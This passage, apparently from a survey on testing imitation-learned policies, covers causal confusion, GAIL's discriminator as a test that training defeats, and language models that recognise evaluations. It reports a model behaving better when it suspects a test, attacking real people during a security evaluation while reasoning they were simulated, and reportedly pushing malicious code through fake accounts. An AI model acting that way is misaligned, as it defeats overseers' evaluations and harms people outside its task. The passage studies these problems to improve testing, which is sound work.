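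In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people instead explain their demonstrations by attaching markers to the important objects and describing what they are doing. In the paper's example, a robot is trained to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl, and it may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. This is closer to a wrong goal than the brake light example is. Dai and colleagues found that robots trained with other methods could rely on the bowl and fail when it was gone, while robots trained with the explanations did better, especially in new situations. The explanations could also help a tester, who would know to move the bowl.

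Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied a case that more data cannot fix. A human operator corrects a robot whose main policy doesn't change, and a small added network learns the corrections. If the main policy would move 5 millimeters to the right and the operator moves 2 to the left, the correction is 7 to the left. An added network that receives the main policy's action as an input can subtract the 5, but must then learn the operator's whole movement from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as imitating the operator from scratch, so the network makes no use of the main policy's skill. When they withheld the main policy's action and collected two hours of human data, success at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10 to 53 percent.

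Some researchers call causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning, because each form has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert what to do, as DAgger does, but this takes a lot of the expert's time. They also mention a dissenting view, which attributes the failures to the change in inputs once a policy acts for itself rather than to causal confusion. Under either explanation, a tester has to put the policy in control before the problem shows.

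### Training against the test

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does put the policy in control, and it uses a comparison with the demonstrator as the training signal. A classifier called the discriminator receives an input x and a response y and outputs a number D(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is high if the record seems to come from the policy. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the discriminator is trained to increase

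average of log D(x, y) over the policy's records + average of log(1 − D(x, y)) over the demonstrator's records,

and the policy is trained to reduce it. The policy plays, the discriminator learns to recognize its records, the policy changes to look more like the demonstrator, and the cycle repeats. A discriminator that always recognizes the source brings the sum close to 0. If the records are indistinguishable, the best it can do is to answer 1/2 every time, which gives 2 log(1/2), or about −1.39.

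GAIL turns the classifier two-sample test into a training method. With a perfect discriminator and unlimited data, successful training would mean that the policy's records match the demonstrator's. GAIL can overcome causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues found that it matched their own method in the hopping task, although it needed about 1,500 episodes. In the Atari games, it did no better than chance.

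A real discriminator can compute only some functions of a record. Xu and colleagues therefore describe GAIL as reducing the largest difference in averages that the discriminator's kind of network can express. Differences that the network can't express can remain. A more flexible discriminator covers more differences but needs more demonstrations, because it can pick up accidental features of the recorded games, which the policy then learns to match.

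After a policy has been trained against the test, passing a similar test is weak evidence that it learned the right goal. Suppose ten of 100 policies have learned a wrong goal, and a test has a power of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If no policy has trained against the test, two of the ten bad policies pass, along with about 86 of the 90 good ones, so only about 2 percent of the policies that pass have a wrong goal. If training has taught every policy to pass, the figure is 10 percent, the same as before the test. The training may have corrected some wrong goals, but one cannot tell from the test result whether it did.

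The test assumes that nobody adjusted the policy to do well on this particular comparison, and it can miss a divergent policy when that assumption fails. New demonstrations keep the false-alarm rate correct but do not restore the power, because the differences that survive training are the ones this kind of classifier cannot detect. The tester also needs a comparison that played no part in training, such as a classifier with other features or a new kind of game level. GAIL's discriminator evaluates one input and response at a time, so a test on whole games could also find differences that it missed, for instance if the player remembers passing a coin and the policy does not. Developers who want to keep a particular test informative can leave its result out of the reward.

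### When a model recognizes a test

A language model may behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests of a fully invariant model would remain trustworthy even if it recognized every one.

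Awareness of being tested is now common in the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

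The 96 percent figure does not show how often the model behaved differently, since it may have considered that it was being tested and carried on as usual. It may also wonder about this during ordinary work, in which case the thought would not distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter criterion. Investigators searched the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. According to cheema, they found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much.

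Divergence can be much harder to detect in testing than in real tasks if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks a promise in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not, while a human demonstrator breaks it in 1 percent. If the model is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs, it breaks the promise in about 1.8 percent of them, and a tester would need about 3,700 runs each from the model and the human to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it is suspicious in only 10 percent of real tasks, it breaks the promise in about 18 percent of those. At that rate, about 40 runs from each would give the same chance of detection.

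The test fails here because its inputs don't represent the inputs the policy will receive in use. A cue that reveals a test is much like the brake light, since it is present in the records but absent in use, except that the tester introduced it, usually by accident.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated, and either would produce good behavior in a test.

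Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which the model tried to attack real people unrelated to its task during a security evaluation. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a harmful difference from the demonstrator, though a pass deserves less confidence if the model suspects a test.

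More realistic tests can partly restore the assumption. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. A tester can check realism by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the model could probably tell them apart too, though a model more capable than the classifier might do so even when the classifier fails.

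The tester can also measure invariance directly by giving the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the responses. This needs no demonstrator, and a clear difference would show that test results do not carry over to real use. But if the model treats both versions as tests, the responses may match without being typical of its ordinary work. Only a comparison on inputs from actual use avoids this problem completely. For example, a demonstrator could respond to a random sample of the tasks the model has handled. The policy is already in use by then, so the test can limit the harm from a divergence but may come too late to prevent it.
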